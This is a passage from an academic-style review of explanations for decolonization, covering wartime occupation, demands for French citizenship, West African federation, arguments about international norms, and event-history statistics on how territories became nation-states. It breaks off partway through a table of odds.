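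The Second World War is Lawrence's best test. Foreign forces occupied eleven French territories, including Vietnam, Algeria, Morocco and Madagascar. Nationalist outbursts followed in nine of them, but in none of the twenty-one territories that stayed under French control. The political scientist Paul MacDonald quotes these figures in a review that forms part of an exchange with Lawrence in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015).

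If the nine outbursts had fallen at random among these 32 territories, the chance of all nine landing in the occupied ones would have been about one in 500,000, so coincidence is not a serious objection. There are other objections. Armies invaded places that mattered strategically, and these tended to be larger than the islands they ignored. Several of the occupied territories were also neighbours under the same Japanese occupation, so they were not fully separate tests. The connection between occupation and outburst was also sometimes weak. The Malagasy rising, for example, began in 1947, about four years after Britain had returned the island to French control.

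This claim is also hard to separate from the one about equality. Martinique and Réunion had political rights and no foreign occupation, so both claims predict that they would be quiet. Morocco and French West Africa are more useful. In Morocco, the French rejected reform in the 1930s, but mass demands for independence began only after the American landings. In French West Africa, most people had no political rights during the war, but no foreign army arrived and there was no nationalist outburst.

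Lawrence suggests several ways a break in control could have helped nationalists. The colonial government had less force to use, and its intermediaries were more likely to desert it. People might also identify more strongly with the nation and see that independence was possible. The first two are material causes and the others concern beliefs, but an occupation could change all four at once. In January 1943 President Roosevelt, who disliked French colonial rule, dined with the sultan of Morocco in Casablanca. Moroccans could see that the French were weaker, and could also hope that a stronger power was on their side.

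The comparison counts against explanations that rely on ideas circulating throughout the empire. People in all 32 territories could learn of France's defeat in 1940 and of the Allies' promises of self-determination. Such news may have helped nationalists everywhere, but it cannot explain why they protested in the streets in Casablanca and not in Dakar.

A change of government among the French was apparently not enough to make colonized peoples demand independence either. In 1940 most of French Equatorial Africa switched from the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Germany, to de Gaulle. *Colonies without Motherlands*, a chapter of *Free French Africa in World War II*, cites historians who think that every territory except Chad switched under outside pressure, often with Vichy officials led away at gunpoint. Africans saw Frenchmen arresting one another, but no nationalist revolt followed.

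The monthly record from Morocco fits the same pattern. Lawrence found that nationalist events were more likely when something had disrupted French authority, and that protesters then preferred large demonstrations to strikes, shop closures or meetings. In quieter times they often used religious or secular holidays as cover, since the police expected crowds on those days. Events elsewhere in the empire, such as a grant of autonomy to another territory, were also associated with protest in Morocco but did not fully account for it. Across the empire, she found no clear relationship between urbanization and nationalist protest. In *Triggering Nationalist Violence* (Lawrence, 2010), she gives a separate explanation for violence, arguing that it broke out when colonial governments repressed leading nationalists and left others to compete for their place.

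Her evidence is weaker where France itself caused the break in control, because the government may have been responding to protest. France agreed to Moroccan independence in November 1955 after a conflict that had killed about 1,000 people, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Morocco (1912-1956)*. Any demonstrations that followed the decision partly resulted from earlier ones. MacDonald also asks whether nationalism in the occupied colonies influenced French policy in the rest of the empire. Lawrence accepts that French decisions and colonial protest affected each other. The wartime comparison mostly avoids this problem, since Moroccans had not caused the American landings.

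### Small islands, India and Malaya

MacDonald doubts that the places where equality succeeded can reveal much about the rest of the empire, because they were small and France had ruled most of them for a long time. Harris Mylonas, the other reviewer, suspects that France may have granted rights to the territories that seemed easiest to absorb. Small territories also depended on France for their security and might not have wanted independence anyway.

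Lawrence replies that French decisions followed ideology and party politics in Paris, not forecasts of nationalist resistance. She also points to Senegal, where France granted rights to and took them away from the same people. That answers part of the objection, but the four Senegalese towns were themselves small and had dealt with France since the seventeenth century. Nobody knows how Algerians would have responded to full equality, because France never offered it in time.

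Lawrence's larger group of cases is the African territories whose people France made citizens in 1946. Their leaders kept demanding fuller equality within the French system for as long as they were making progress towards it. MacDonald argues that if every concession led to another demand, perhaps nothing short of full citizenship would have satisfied Africans, and that France was never going to grant it. Lawrence answers that citizens normally go on making demands, as workers and women in France did. She seems right about what Africans wanted, but she concedes that their growing demands made equality less attractive to French politicians, which supports MacDonald's case that equality could not have lasted.

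The British Empire is a harder test. India stayed under British control throughout the war, yet nationalists mobilized there on a huge scale. Lawrence replies that Indians had begun mobilizing well before the war, and that a movement is easier to sustain than to start. This is plausible, but it leaves the start of the Indian movement unexplained. Malaya poses the opposite problem, since Japan occupied it but Britain quickly restored its authority and calmed nationalist demands with constitutional concessions. Lawrence points out that Malayans did mobilize after the invasion, and that France also restored control in Algeria and Madagascar. Among the French territories, only Syria and Lebanon became independent at the end of the war, so a break in control can explain when people demanded independence but not when they gained it.

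Mylonas also questions whether demands for equality differed from nationalism. He suggests that an Algerian who wanted to be a French citizen could be called a French nationalist who wanted the nation to include Muslims. Lawrence thinks this confuses citizenship with nationhood. The négritude movement, to which Senghor belonged, demanded French citizenship while insisting on a distinct African identity. Moroccans asked for a say in government although France had never offered them citizenship. The distinction seems worth keeping, if only because Mylonas's terms would make both a railwayman who wanted French wages and a guerrilla fighting for independence nationalists, though of different nations.

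Mylonas asks a better question, which is why so many disappointed reformers chose the nation-state after France refused equality. The answer is not obvious, since they could have turned to communism, pan-Arabism or federation instead.

### Federation in French West Africa

In 1955 Mamadou Dia, later Senegal's first prime minister, called the nation-state an "imperialist concept" and said the multinational state should replace it. French West Africa had eight territories, each with between half a million and four million people. Almost all its political leaders thought these territories would remain poor and subordinate as separate countries. Cooper finds that most leaders, from the radical Sékou Touré of Guinea to the conservative Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, wanted some kind of federation with France.

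The African politicians who favored a federation with France opposed colonial rule. African deputies in Paris had helped win the reforms of 1946, which let new citizens keep their own laws on marriage and inheritance, as people in the four Senegalese towns already did. A federation would give Africans access to a rich country's resources and let them cooperate with one another. Senghor and others also valued the French tradition of the rights of man, which they hoped to combine with African traditions.

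By the mid-1950s Senghor had worked out a plan with three levels. Each territory would run its local affairs. A West African federation would have its own legislature and executive, and would join France in a confederation as a free and equal member. Houphouët-Boigny objected to the middle level and wanted each territory to join France directly. Côte d'Ivoire had the best agricultural resources in the region, so he probably did not want a West African government spending the territory's revenue on poorer neighbours.

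In 1946 de Gaulle had also called for a federation for the 110 million people under the French flag, fewer than half of whom lived in European France. But he wanted it to remain French, while Dia wanted it to move towards equality between Africans and Europeans. By the mid-1950s French leaders feared that refusing African demands would start a second anticolonial struggle alongside the one in Algeria, and that granting them would be very expensive.

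The framework law of 1956 moved power to the individual territories rather than to French West Africa as a whole. Lawrence explains that elections were already territorial and the federal institutions were weak, so politics increasingly centred on the territorial capitals. A politician who wanted a West African state now had to win office in a territory such as Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire, then persuade his colleagues there to give up some of their new powers.

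Federation still had serious support at the end of the 1950s. In a referendum in September 1958, only Guinea chose immediate independence, while the other West African territories joined a new French Community. In 1959 Senegal and the French Sudan formed the Mali Federation, which became independent in June 1960 but broke up that August. Cooper concludes that France and West Africa ended up with a form of government that neither had wanted for most of the previous fifteen years.

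MacDonald thinks something like the nation-state may have been a practical necessity, and asks what would have held such a large and unequal federation together. Lawrence doubts that the outcome was inevitable, but claims only that progress towards equality kept people from demanding independence, not that equality would have prevented independence. Chance can also be overstated, and the essay *Empire and Nationalism* quotes the historian Aviel Roshwald's warning against treating contingency as "historical-explanation-by-default". Federation failed for identifiable reasons, including differences in wealth, France's reluctance to share power and the rivalry between African leaders, none of which required West Africans to believe that Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire was a nation.

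The idea of political equality was popular in much of the French Empire, including places that never had a nationalist revolt, so it does not explain where revolts began. Foreign occupation explains where they began much better, but it does not explain what the protesters wanted. In the 1930s Moroccans had asked for a share in governing their country under the protectorate, and France had refused, so by the time American troops arrived, Moroccan activists had years of evidence that reform would not work. West Africans had more reason to keep seeking reform, because in 1946 France had given them some of what they asked for.

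## Studies of moral argument and international norms

Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, was among the poorest territories in French West Africa. After 1945 it had no nationalist revolt, and France could have held it with very few soldiers. It still became independent in August 1960. Studies of protest cannot explain such a case, because there was too little protest. Some political scientists argue that colonies like Upper Volta became independent because governments everywhere had accepted a new rule about who was entitled to a state.

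Neta Crawford (2002) makes this case at the greatest length in *Argument and Change in World Politics*, which follows five hundred years of argument about colonies, from the Spanish conquest of the Americas to the struggle over southern Africa. According to Drieschová's (2005) review of the book, she asks why colonial rule ended after thousands of years and, for the first time, did not come back. European countries had lost colonies through weakness before. France lost most of its first empire in 1763 but began conquering Algeria in 1830, and Britain expanded in India after losing its American colonies. After 1945, no European country that lost an overseas empire built another.

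### Reading arguments as evidence

Scholars of moral argument read speeches, sermons, treaties, reports to the League of Nations and debates at the United Nations to find the reasons people gave for keeping or ending colonial rule, and the reasons they stopped giving. If ministers used a justification freely in 1880 but avoided it in 1950, it had probably stopped persuading anyone whose opinion mattered to them.

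Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, but they can study the written justifications people give in response to it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the example of the United States explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, which it would not have done if nobody objected to them. They also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it might explain. A historian who counts new states as evidence of the norm against colonial rule cannot then use the norm to explain those states. By this method, Portugal's decision to call its colonies "overseas provinces" is evidence of the norm, even though Portugal did not intend to leave.

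Crawford sorts political arguments into four kinds. Practical arguments are about what works in society, scientific ones are about nature, ethical ones are about what is right, and identity arguments are about how people of a certain kind behave. Supporters of empire used all four, often together. In 1930 Léon Archimbaud, a member of the French parliament, said the colonies offered France power and prosperity, and ended with an identity argument, "France will be a great colonizing power, or it will cease to be France." In her chapter *Ethical argument and argument analysis*, Crawford treats ethical arguments as the hardest test of her theory, because people who make them try to persuade others without force.

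An ethical argument usually applies a general principle to a particular case, and opponents can accept the principle but deny that it covers the case. In 1550 and 1551 the Spanish friar Bartolomé de Las Casas debated the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda over whether Spain could justly make war on the Indians of the Americas. Řezanka (2004), in another review of Crawford's book, summarizes the debate. Sepúlveda argued that practices such as human sacrifice violated natural law and that the Indians lacked human intelligence. Las Casas replied that they had a culture and rights of their own, so the two men could disagree about the war even if they agreed on how to treat human beings.

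By 1919 the usual justification for colonial rule had changed. The League of Nations' founding treaty described the inhabitants of Germany's former colonies as "not yet able to stand by themselves". This was still condescending, but much harder to defend indefinitely, because the inhabitants could ask when they would be considered ready.

### From the slave trade to the mandates

In Crawford's theory, change begins when an argument makes an accepted belief hard to hold. Opponents of slavery persuaded many Europeans that enslaved Africans were people like themselves, which contradicted the belief that some people were born to serve. Drieschová points out that such an argument must challenge one belief while fitting others the audience already holds, or the audience will not understand it.

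Once enough people doubt the belief, the practice no longer seems normal, and slave owners have to defend it. Reformers can then win allies, change laws and set up institutions to enforce them. The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 after years of mass petitions. The Royal Navy then acted against slave traders from countries that had not accepted the ban, so even the clearest success in Crawford's book depended on force as well as persuasion.

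Reformers can build on moral arguments that earlier reformers have won. Because slavery was already accepted as wrong, opponents of forced labour only had to show that the practice resembled it, and in 1930 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention against forced labour. In the chapter *Self-determination*, Crawford argues that such campaigns, between 1750 and the 1930s, removed so many of the practices that made up colonialism that it was "not quite the same institution" by the time it ended. She sees decolonization after 1945 mainly as putting into practice beliefs that people had already argued for.

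Crawford acknowledges that the abolitionists had not intended this. For a long time their victory even helped empire expand. European governments cited the suppression of slavery as a reason to conquer Africa, where colonial employers then used forced labour in place of slaves.

Crawford gives a large role to the League of Nations mandates. The countries that governed these territories had to report each year to the Permanent Mandates Commission, which could criticize them but not punish them. She thinks the milder methods the commission encouraged then spread to ordinary colonies.

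South West Africa, now Namibia, is a difficult case for this claim. In 1922 South Africa, which held the mandate, sent aircraft against the Bondelswarts, a small people who had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred of them. Crawford answers that South Africa could have annexed the territory but did not. Drieschová objects that South Africa was still a British dominion, and that Britain would not have wanted it to annex territory on its own initiative. This objection is stronger for the 1920s than for 1946, when South Africa controlled its own foreign policy and asked the UN General Assembly to approve annexation. The Assembly refused, and South Africa ruled the territory until 1990 without formally annexing it. The norm therefore affected the territory's legal status decades before it did much for the people who lived there.

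Crawford's sequence is most convincing where reformers clearly built on an earlier victory, as they did when they compared forced labour to slavery. The last step is weaker, because a government can abolish forced labour and keep its colonies, as France tried to do in 1946.

### Four centuries without effect

Las Casas attacked Spanish conquest in 1550, and Spain kept most of its American empire for another 270 years. European philosophers condemned colonialism in the eighteenth century, before Europeans conquered most of Africa. If the arguments were available all along, some other factor seems to have determined when they succeeded.

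Crawford replies that moral arguments did change colonialism, but one part at a time. They ended the slave trade, then slavery, then much forced labour, and each change took decades. Colonial rule itself was the last to end because it seemed natural as long as people accepted the practices and racial beliefs that supported it.

This is a fair answer, but it makes Crawford's theory hard to refute, as Drieschová complains. When Marxists say that economic domination has replaced colonial rule, Crawford answers that such domination is fairly new and that arguments against it have not had time to develop. One could say the same of any continuing injustice. The order of events is a better test. The theory would be seriously weakened if governments had usually given up colonies before anyone influential had called colonial rule wrong, but there are few if any such cases after 1945.

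The order of events explains less about timing. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed that the League's treaty recognize the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals regardless of race. Most of the delegates who voted supported the proposal, but Woodrow Wilson, as chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. In 1945 the UN Charter endorsed human rights "without distinction as to race". The argument for racial equality had not improved much in those twenty-six years, but Europeans had suffered under a German state organized around racial hierarchy, and it had taken a world war to defeat it. The war bankrupted the colonial powers and discredited racism at the same time, so ideas and material causes are hard to separate here.

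### Sovereignty by right

The political scientist Robert Jackson concentrated on the rules for becoming a state. Goldstein and Keohane included his essay *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* (Jackson, 1993) in their volume as an example of ideas as road maps. In Jackson's account, until the late 1950s a territory had to show that it could govern itself before other states would recognize it, and European governments decided whether it had passed. After that, any colony qualified for statehood, whether or not it had shown that it could govern itself.

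Jackson (1987), in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, calls many of the new countries "quasi-states", independent largely by international courtesy. In his terms, they had negative sovereignty, a legal right to be free from outside interference, but little positive sovereignty, the capacity to provide order and services to their citizens.

The Congo and Rhodesia allow a rough test of whether recognition depended more on a right to independence or on the capacity to govern. Within two weeks of independence in 1960, the Congo's government had lost control of its army and of Katanga, its richest province, which declared its own independence with Belgian help. Katanga had copper revenue and a working administration, but no country recognized it, and UN troops ended its secession in January 1963. Rhodesia's white government ran an effective state for fourteen years after 1965,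 also without recognition from any country. Governments had practical reasons to shun both, since African states might retaliate against those that did not. But if recognition had depended mainly on capacity, Katanga and Rhodesia would have had stronger claims to it than the Congo.

Jackson supports his view partly by eliminating the alternatives, as *Human rights and the social construction of sovereignty* (Reus-Smit, 2001) explains. Nationalist movements varied too much in strength to threaten colonial rule everywhere. Economic pressures pushed both for and against withdrawal, because the war also revived British interest in some colonies. American pressure to decolonize eased as the Cold War intensified. Europe became weaker after 1945, but the historian R. F. Holland doubted that it became weaker relative to a colony such as Upper Volta.

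Jackson rules out material causes too quickly. He shows that no single one was present everywhere, but several could have worked together. A cause that operated in only a few colonies could also have had general effects if governments learned from one another, as Belgium did from the war in Algeria. France may have let Upper Volta go because it did not want another Algeria, or because it had already conceded independence to neighbouring colonies.

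Daniel Philpott's *Revolutions in Sovereignty* (2001) puts more weight on how ideas reached the people who made decisions. Philpott compares decolonization with the Peace of Westphalia and thinks ideas caused both, whereas Krasner used Westphalia as an example of ideas that merely justified existing practice. In Philpott's view, Protestant beliefs created a demand for sovereign states in the seventeenth century, and beliefs in nationalism and racial equality extended sovereignty to the colonies in the twentieth.

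Philpott argues that ideas first change what some people want. These converts then organize, protest and vote, which makes the old policy harder to sustain for leaders who are still unconvinced. A Conservative minister in 1960 could therefore carry out an idea he did not believe in. This is a plausible description of how Britain left Africa, though much of what Philpott counts as the social power of ideas is material leverage used by people who believe in those ideas. His theory differs from the material explanations more in how far back it traces the causes of what happened in 1960 than in its account of the events themselves.

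### Making self-determination a human right

Christian Reus-Smit agrees with Jackson that the rule about statehood changed, but criticizes him for never explaining why. He argues that recently independent countries changed the rule by "grafting" self-determination onto human rights, which other governments had already endorsed.

An older version of self-determination had been much less useful to colonies. Wilson made the principle famous at the end of the First World War, but Klabbers (2019), in *Shrinking Self-determination*, notes that Wilson's enthusiasm waned when an Irish delegation asked him to apply it. Wilson also thought of peoples as ethnic groups with a shared language and culture. Most African and Asian colonies contained many such groups, so colonial governments could say, for example, that Nigerians were not a people and had no right to self-determination.

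The standard then changed over about twenty years. In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Churchill and Roosevelt said they wished to see self-government restored to peoples who had lost it by force. Churchill denied that this covered India, which suggests that many people had read it that way. The UN Charter of 1945 required colonial powers to develop self-government in their colonies, but it mentioned independence as a goal only for the trust territories, the successors to the League's mandates. It also still used the phrase "sacred trust" and referred to peoples at different stages of advancement.

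In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia got the General Assembly to ask for a study of self-determination as part of its work on human rights treaties. The next year thirteen countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, asked the Assembly to write the right into those treaties, arguing that no other human right was secure without it. In a resolution of December 1952, the Assembly called it "a prerequisite to the full enjoyment of all fundamental human rights". Once self-determination was tied to rights that Nigerians held as human beings, a colonial official could hardly reject their claim to it by disputing whether they were a nation.

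The sponsors' motives were mixed. Saudi Arabia had abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and did not abolish slavery until 1962. But Reus-Smit gives good evidence that some of the others were sincere. India and Lebanon argued in 1951 that people could not fully enjoy economic rights until they had civil and political ones. India also wanted individuals to be able to complain directly to the United Nations about their own governments, which Britain and the United States opposed. A government that cared only about embarrassing the colonial powers would not have wanted to give its own citizens that right.

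According to *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s*, most historians of human rights treat self-determination as part of the history of decolonization rather than of human rights, and Western governments in the 1970s did not agree that it was a fundamental human right. This counts against the idea that linking self-determination to human rights convinced everyone, but Reus-Smit needs only the weaker claim that the link left colonial governments without a respectable reply.

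On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and the United States. Several colonial powers plainly disagreed with it, but none was willing to vote against it. The resolution declared that lack of preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", rejecting the main justification that colonial governments had used since 1919. Mellish (2026), in *An English School Analysis of Colonialism, Decolonization and the Emergence of the Post-Colonial States*, credits post-colonial leaders with passing the resolution and sees it as the basis of a new understanding of sovereignty.

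Reus-Smit later extended his argument to other empires. *Struggles for Individual Rights and the Expansion of the International System* (Reus-Smit 2011) describes five waves of new states, beginning with the Westphalian settlement and the independence of Latin America. In the book that followed, Reus-Smit (2013) argues that subject peoples first demanded new individual rights within an empire and sought independence when the empire refused them. Spanish Americans, for example, asked for equal representation in the parliament that met at Cádiz in 1810 and did not get it. Lawrence found a similar pattern in the French Empire, but her evidence also shows that a refusal was not enough to start a mass movement.

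### Power, motives and dates

A follower of Krasner would say that the norm changed because the distribution of power changed. The United States and the Soviet Union had few formal colonies and gained from making colonial rule look illegitimate, so the UN documents may only record what the two strongest countries wanted. *Protean power and revolutions in rights*, a later chapter by Reus-Smit, counters that the United States ended up siding with the colonial powers against a right to self-determination. Its abstention on Resolution 1514 is consistent with this. The countries that pressed hardest for the right were weak ones, which used the United Nations because they had few other sources of influence. But they needed the superpowers to compete for their support, and a single dominant power friendly to Europe could probably have ignored them.

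Another objection is that people who talk about principles may have other motives. Knudsen, in *Moments of Self-determination*, finds that governments and movements have invoked self-determination at the main international moments to make their actions look legitimate. Their speeches can still be evidence of what their audiences believed, since a speaker who wants legitimacy has to guess what those beliefs are. An insincere promise can also cause trouble for those who make it, as the French discovered when African railwaymen took their talk of equality literally. Evidence about what ministers themselves believed has to come from private papers such as Attlee's note on India.

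The dates are a more serious problem. By December 1960 most of French Africa was already independent and Britain had decided to leave much of its own African territory, so Resolution 1514 cannot have caused either decision. Those who think norms mattered can reply that the standard had changed earlier. Judge Robinson's separate opinion at the International Court of Justice records that the General Assembly voted 36 to 11, with 12 abstentions, to put a right of self-determination into the draft human rights treaty. This was in the early 1950s, when only four of the United Nations' sixty members were African, including South Africa. But in January 1959, after a majority at the United Nations had supported self-determination for most of a decade, British officials still expected to rule Kenya until about 1975.

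Crawford's chapter *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation* concedes that economic and military explanations of the end of colonialism are powerful rivals to hers. She accepts that colonies became less profitable, but attributes this partly to reformers, who had made governments pay for schools and hospitals. The history of French West Africa partly fits this account, but even after 1946 France spent far more on its colonial wars than on civil subsidies, so reform was not what made the empire expensive.

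Řezanka notes that she does not focus much on the social and economic side of decolonization, and argues that colonial systems collapsed once they could no longer compete. His position is harder to defend than hers, because Britain gave up Malaya while it was the empire's largest dollar earner, and Portugal kept fighting in colonies that were becoming less important to it.

Crawford argues that European governments still had the weapons to win colonial wars, but that their own societies no longer accepted the methods needed to do so. Yet France and Britain used torture and mass detention in the 1950s, and British voters re-elected the government responsible for the killings at the Hola detention camp in Kenya. Moral objections seem to have restrained governments mainly when the methods became public, and then only slowly.

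Her counterfactuals ask what a government could have done if it had felt no such limits. One concerns South Africa, which had nuclear weapons by the 1980s and did not use them against the independence movement in Namibia. This is a poor test, because guerrillas scattered across southern Angola offered no sensible target for a nuclear bomb. The sanctions against South Africa are better evidence for her argument. Governments imposed them at some cost to their own trade, although Drieschová notes that nobody did the same to Russia or China.

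Drieschová's conclusion is more modest than Crawford's. She thinks ethical arguments determine what a democratic government can no longer get away with, and ordinary interests determine what it does within those limits. Her account allows for the effect of debts and troop shortages on timing, and it also explains why some options were no longer available.

### What replaced the colonies

A government short of money can sell its colonies instead of freeing them. After losing a war to the United States in 1898, Spain accepted $20 million for the Philippines and then sold most of its remaining Pacific islands to Germany. Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States in 1917. In 1945 Britain owed far more than Spain ever had and held dozens of colonies, but it never offered Jamaica or the Gold Coast to its American creditors. It came closest in 1940, when it leased the United States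 sites for bases in several Caribbean colonies in return for old destroyers.

The British cabinets that argued over money after 1945 do not seem to have considered selling inhabited colonies, even to reject the idea. The Americans may not have wanted Jamaica, since bases cost less than governing the island, but no theory of imperial bankruptcy predicts that the British would fail to consider a sale. Their failure to do so makes sense if politicians had come to think that colonies ultimately belonged to the people who lived in them.

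Norms also explain the independence of very small states better than material causes do. In 1954 a British minister, Henry Hopkinson, told the House of Commons, while speaking about Cyprus, that some territories could never expect full independence. Cyprus became independent six years later with fewer than 600,000 people. The Gambia, a strip of land along a river inside Senegal, could not pay for its own government, and a UN team studied how it might join Senegal. It became a separate state in 1965 with a British subsidy. Tuvalu became independent in 1978 with fewer than 10,000 people, who had voted overwhelmingly to separate from the larger Gilbert Islands.

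None of these places had the material leverage to force Britain out, except Cyprus, where there was an armed revolt. Britain wanted to save money, and open trade made it easier for tiny countries to survive, but neither required Britain to give Tuvalu the same legal standing as France. It could have kept the islands cheaply, attached them to Fiji or given them to Australia. By the 1970s, a British government that wanted to leave had to ask the islanders what they wanted, and it was difficult to overrule their answer.

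Promises of self-government are weaker evidence, because governments often made them when they needed something. Britain promised India self-government in 1917 and again in 1942, both times during a war in which it depended on Indian soldiers. France did not feel bound to make such a promise in early 1944, when a conference of French colonial officials at Brazzaville ruled out self-government even in the distant future. Two years later, the preamble to the new French constitution referred to leading colonial peoples to the freedom to govern themselves. Pressure from African and Asian subjects, whose help France had just needed, affected that wording, and the norm may have as well.

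It is harder to explain why conquest did not resume. Many new African states had armies of a few thousand men or fewer, so a European country could easily have retaken these states. In February 1964, French paratroopers reversed a coup in Gabon within about two days and restored President Léon M'ba, but France left Gabon its sovereignty.

Cost alone does not explain why France did not annex Gabon in 1964. A friendly president was cheaper than a colonial administration, but friendly local rulers had been available in the nineteenth century too. In 1881 France kept the bey of Tunis on his throne and still took control of his foreign policy by treaty. France also feared then that Italy would take Tunisia if it did not, whereas in 1964 no other state was likely to annex Gabon, so France had much less reason to do so. Governments may have stopped annexing territory because they thought it was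 wrong or because they expected others to stop as well, and the two probably reinforced each other.

Conquest did not disappear, and some of the new states attempted it themselves. India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, and most Asian and African governments saw this as the end of a colony. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, finds that conquests and boundary changes have become rarer, and that other countries often refuse to recognize the results of wars that still occur. He doubts that a norm protecting borders is enough to explain the whole pattern, and his title suggests a broader change in the legitimacy of war.

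East Timor shows both the strength and the weakness of the standard of self-determination. Indonesia invaded the Portuguese colony in December 1975 and annexed it the next year. The United Nations refused to recognize the annexation, but the United States and other Western governments kept arming Indonesia, and more than 100,000 Timorese died under the occupation. Indonesia allowed a vote only in 1999, after a financial crisis and the fall of its president, Suharto. The United Nations organized the vote, and almost four in five Timorese chose independence. Because the United Nations had never accepted the annexation, East Timor still had a legal right to self-determination, and it became a state in 2002.

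## Statistical studies across many territories

Upper Volta and East Timor suggest that norms mattered, but anyone who prefers another cause can find colonies that support it. Since about 1990, some sociologists and political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by putting as many territories as possible into one dataset and asking which conditions usually came before independence.

### How event history analysis works

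Most of these researchers use event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates what makes an event more likely in a given year. In a study of decolonization, Kenya might have one line of data for each year. Each line records conditions such as whether Kenyans had a nationalist organization and whether Britain was at war, along with whether Kenya became independent that year. The entry for independence is "no" until 1963, when it becomes "yes" and Kenya leaves the dataset.

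The researcher then estimates how much each condition raised or lowered the chance of a "yes", allowing for the other conditions. The method works with conditions that change during a colony's life and with colonies that never became independent. Martinique, for example, is still French, so it counts as a "no" in every year.

The result is an association, which can be misleading. Suppose a metropole decides to leave and therefore stops arresting politicians. Parties appear, and independence follows two years later. In the data, parties will come before independence, although the metropole's decision caused both.

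### Old colonies and young ones

The sociologist David Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, measured time both by the calendar and by how long each territory had been a colony. He found that the rate at which colonies became independent varied greatly from one historical period to another but hardly at all with a colony's age. For example, Jamaica had been British for just over three hundred years and Kenya for less than seventy, but Jamaica became independent in August 1962 and Kenya in December 1963.

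This counts against the transfer of power model, which holds that colonial rule prepared colonies for self-government and ended when they were ready. If that were right, older colonies should usually have become independent first. Strang concludes that the main causes of decolonization lay outside the colonies.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because a colony's age is a poor measure of what was happening inside it. Towns, schools, trade unions and newspapers grew in old and new colonies during the same decades. If they helped to cause independence, the rate of independence would still depend on the date rather than the colony's age. "Outside" is also a broad category that includes world wars, American loans and United Nations resolutions.

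Strang attributes the changes in the rate of decolonization to a dominant world power, anticolonial discourse, and diffusion, in which independence in one colony made it more likely in others. In an earlier study covering 1870 to 1987, he found that colonies were more likely to become independent when one power dominated the world economy, and that independence came faster after the General Assembly's anticolonial declaration of 1960. Colonies of countries with strong navies were less likely to become independent.

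The argument about a dominant power comes from the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein. A country that can outsell everyone else wants access to every market, so it gains when other countries lose their protected colonial markets. But Wallerstein counted only three such powers since 1600: the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The dataset therefore has only a few periods of dominance to compare, however many colonies it contains, and other things also changed between those periods.

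Dating anticolonial discourse from 1960 causes a similar problem. A variable that starts in that year also captures the effects of whatever else was new, including the Algerian war's effect on France and Macleod's arrival at the Colonial Office. Most of French Africa had also become independent before the General Assembly voted.

In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994), Strang suggests why countries with broad citizenship at home found it awkward to keep an empire. As Europeans gained political and social rights, the gap between them and their colonial subjects grew. Colonized people learned the metropole's model of the state and asked for the same for themselves. Governments were unwilling to make them full members, but found it distasteful to crush movements that appealed to their own principles. This is close to what happened in French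 West Africa and resembles Lawrence's account of refused equality. If Strang is right, democracies should have lost their colonies sooner than other countries, but later statistics did not confirm this.

### A study of 145 territories

Those later statistics come from the largest study of this kind, by the sociologists Andreas Wimmer and Yuval Feinstein, in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (2010). They followed 145 territories, using the borders of 2001, until each became a nation-state. The dataset includes Latin America and the land empires of the Habsburgs, Ottomans and Russians as well as the colonies of Asia and Africa. When several governments ruled parts of a territory, Wimmer and Feinstein combined figures from each, so their data for Poland in the 1870s come from Russia, Germany and Austria.

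Wimmer and Feinstein counted a territory as a nation-state once it controlled its own foreign policy and had a written constitution that based authority on a nation of equal citizens. They included dictatorships that claimed to rule in the name of the people, even if the government ignored the constitution, but not independent absolute monarchies. By 2001, 139 of the territories had become nation-states.

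Wimmer and Feinstein tested several well-known theories of nationalism. Ernest Gellner had argued that industry needs mobile workers with a common language and education, which leads to nationalism and then to nation-states. Wimmer and Feinstein used the length of railway track as a measure of industrialization and found that it had no reliable effect on the creation of nation-states. Latin America had become independent before it industrialized, and much of Africa while it had little industry, whereas the industrial republics of the Soviet Union became independent only in 1991.

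Literacy had no reliable effect either, although Benedict Anderson had argued that people who read newspapers and books in the same language come to imagine themselves as a nation. Communist and colonial governments had taught large numbers of people to read long before those people got nation-states. Direct rule seemed, if anything, to make a nation-state less likely, though other theorists had expected it to provoke nationalist resistance. That result depended mostly on a few Middle Eastern monarchies that spent heavily on their subjects.

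More immediate conditions did matter. A territory was more likely to become a nation-state if people had founded a national organization, if there had recently been wars in the territory or elsewhere in its empire, and if neighbours or other parts of the empire had recently become nation-states. It was less likely to become one if the empire's centre was powerful.

### What the coefficients mean

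Wimmer and Feinstein report their estimates as coefficients, which are easier to understand as changes in odds. A chance of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. Raising e, about 2.718, to the power of a condition's coefficient gives the number by which that condition multiplies the odds. The coefficient for having a national organization is 1.087, and e to the power of 1.087 is about 2.97, so an organization roughly triples the odds. Each war elsewhere in the empire has a coefficient of 0.297, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

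The table applies the estimates from their main model to an invented colony. It starts with a yearly chance of 1 percent, close to the average in their data, and adds one condition at a time.

| Condition added to the invented colony | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Yearly chance after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% |
| A national organization exists | 1.087 | 2.97 | 2.9% |
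| The organization is 30 years old | 30 × 0.007 | 1.23 | 3.6% |
| Two wars elsewhere in the empire in the past year | 2 × 0.297 | 1.81 | 6.3% |
| One neighbour became a nation-state in the past five years | 0.512 | 1.67 | 10.0% |
| Three other territories in the empire did so in the past five years | 3 × 0.124 | 1.45 | 13.9% |

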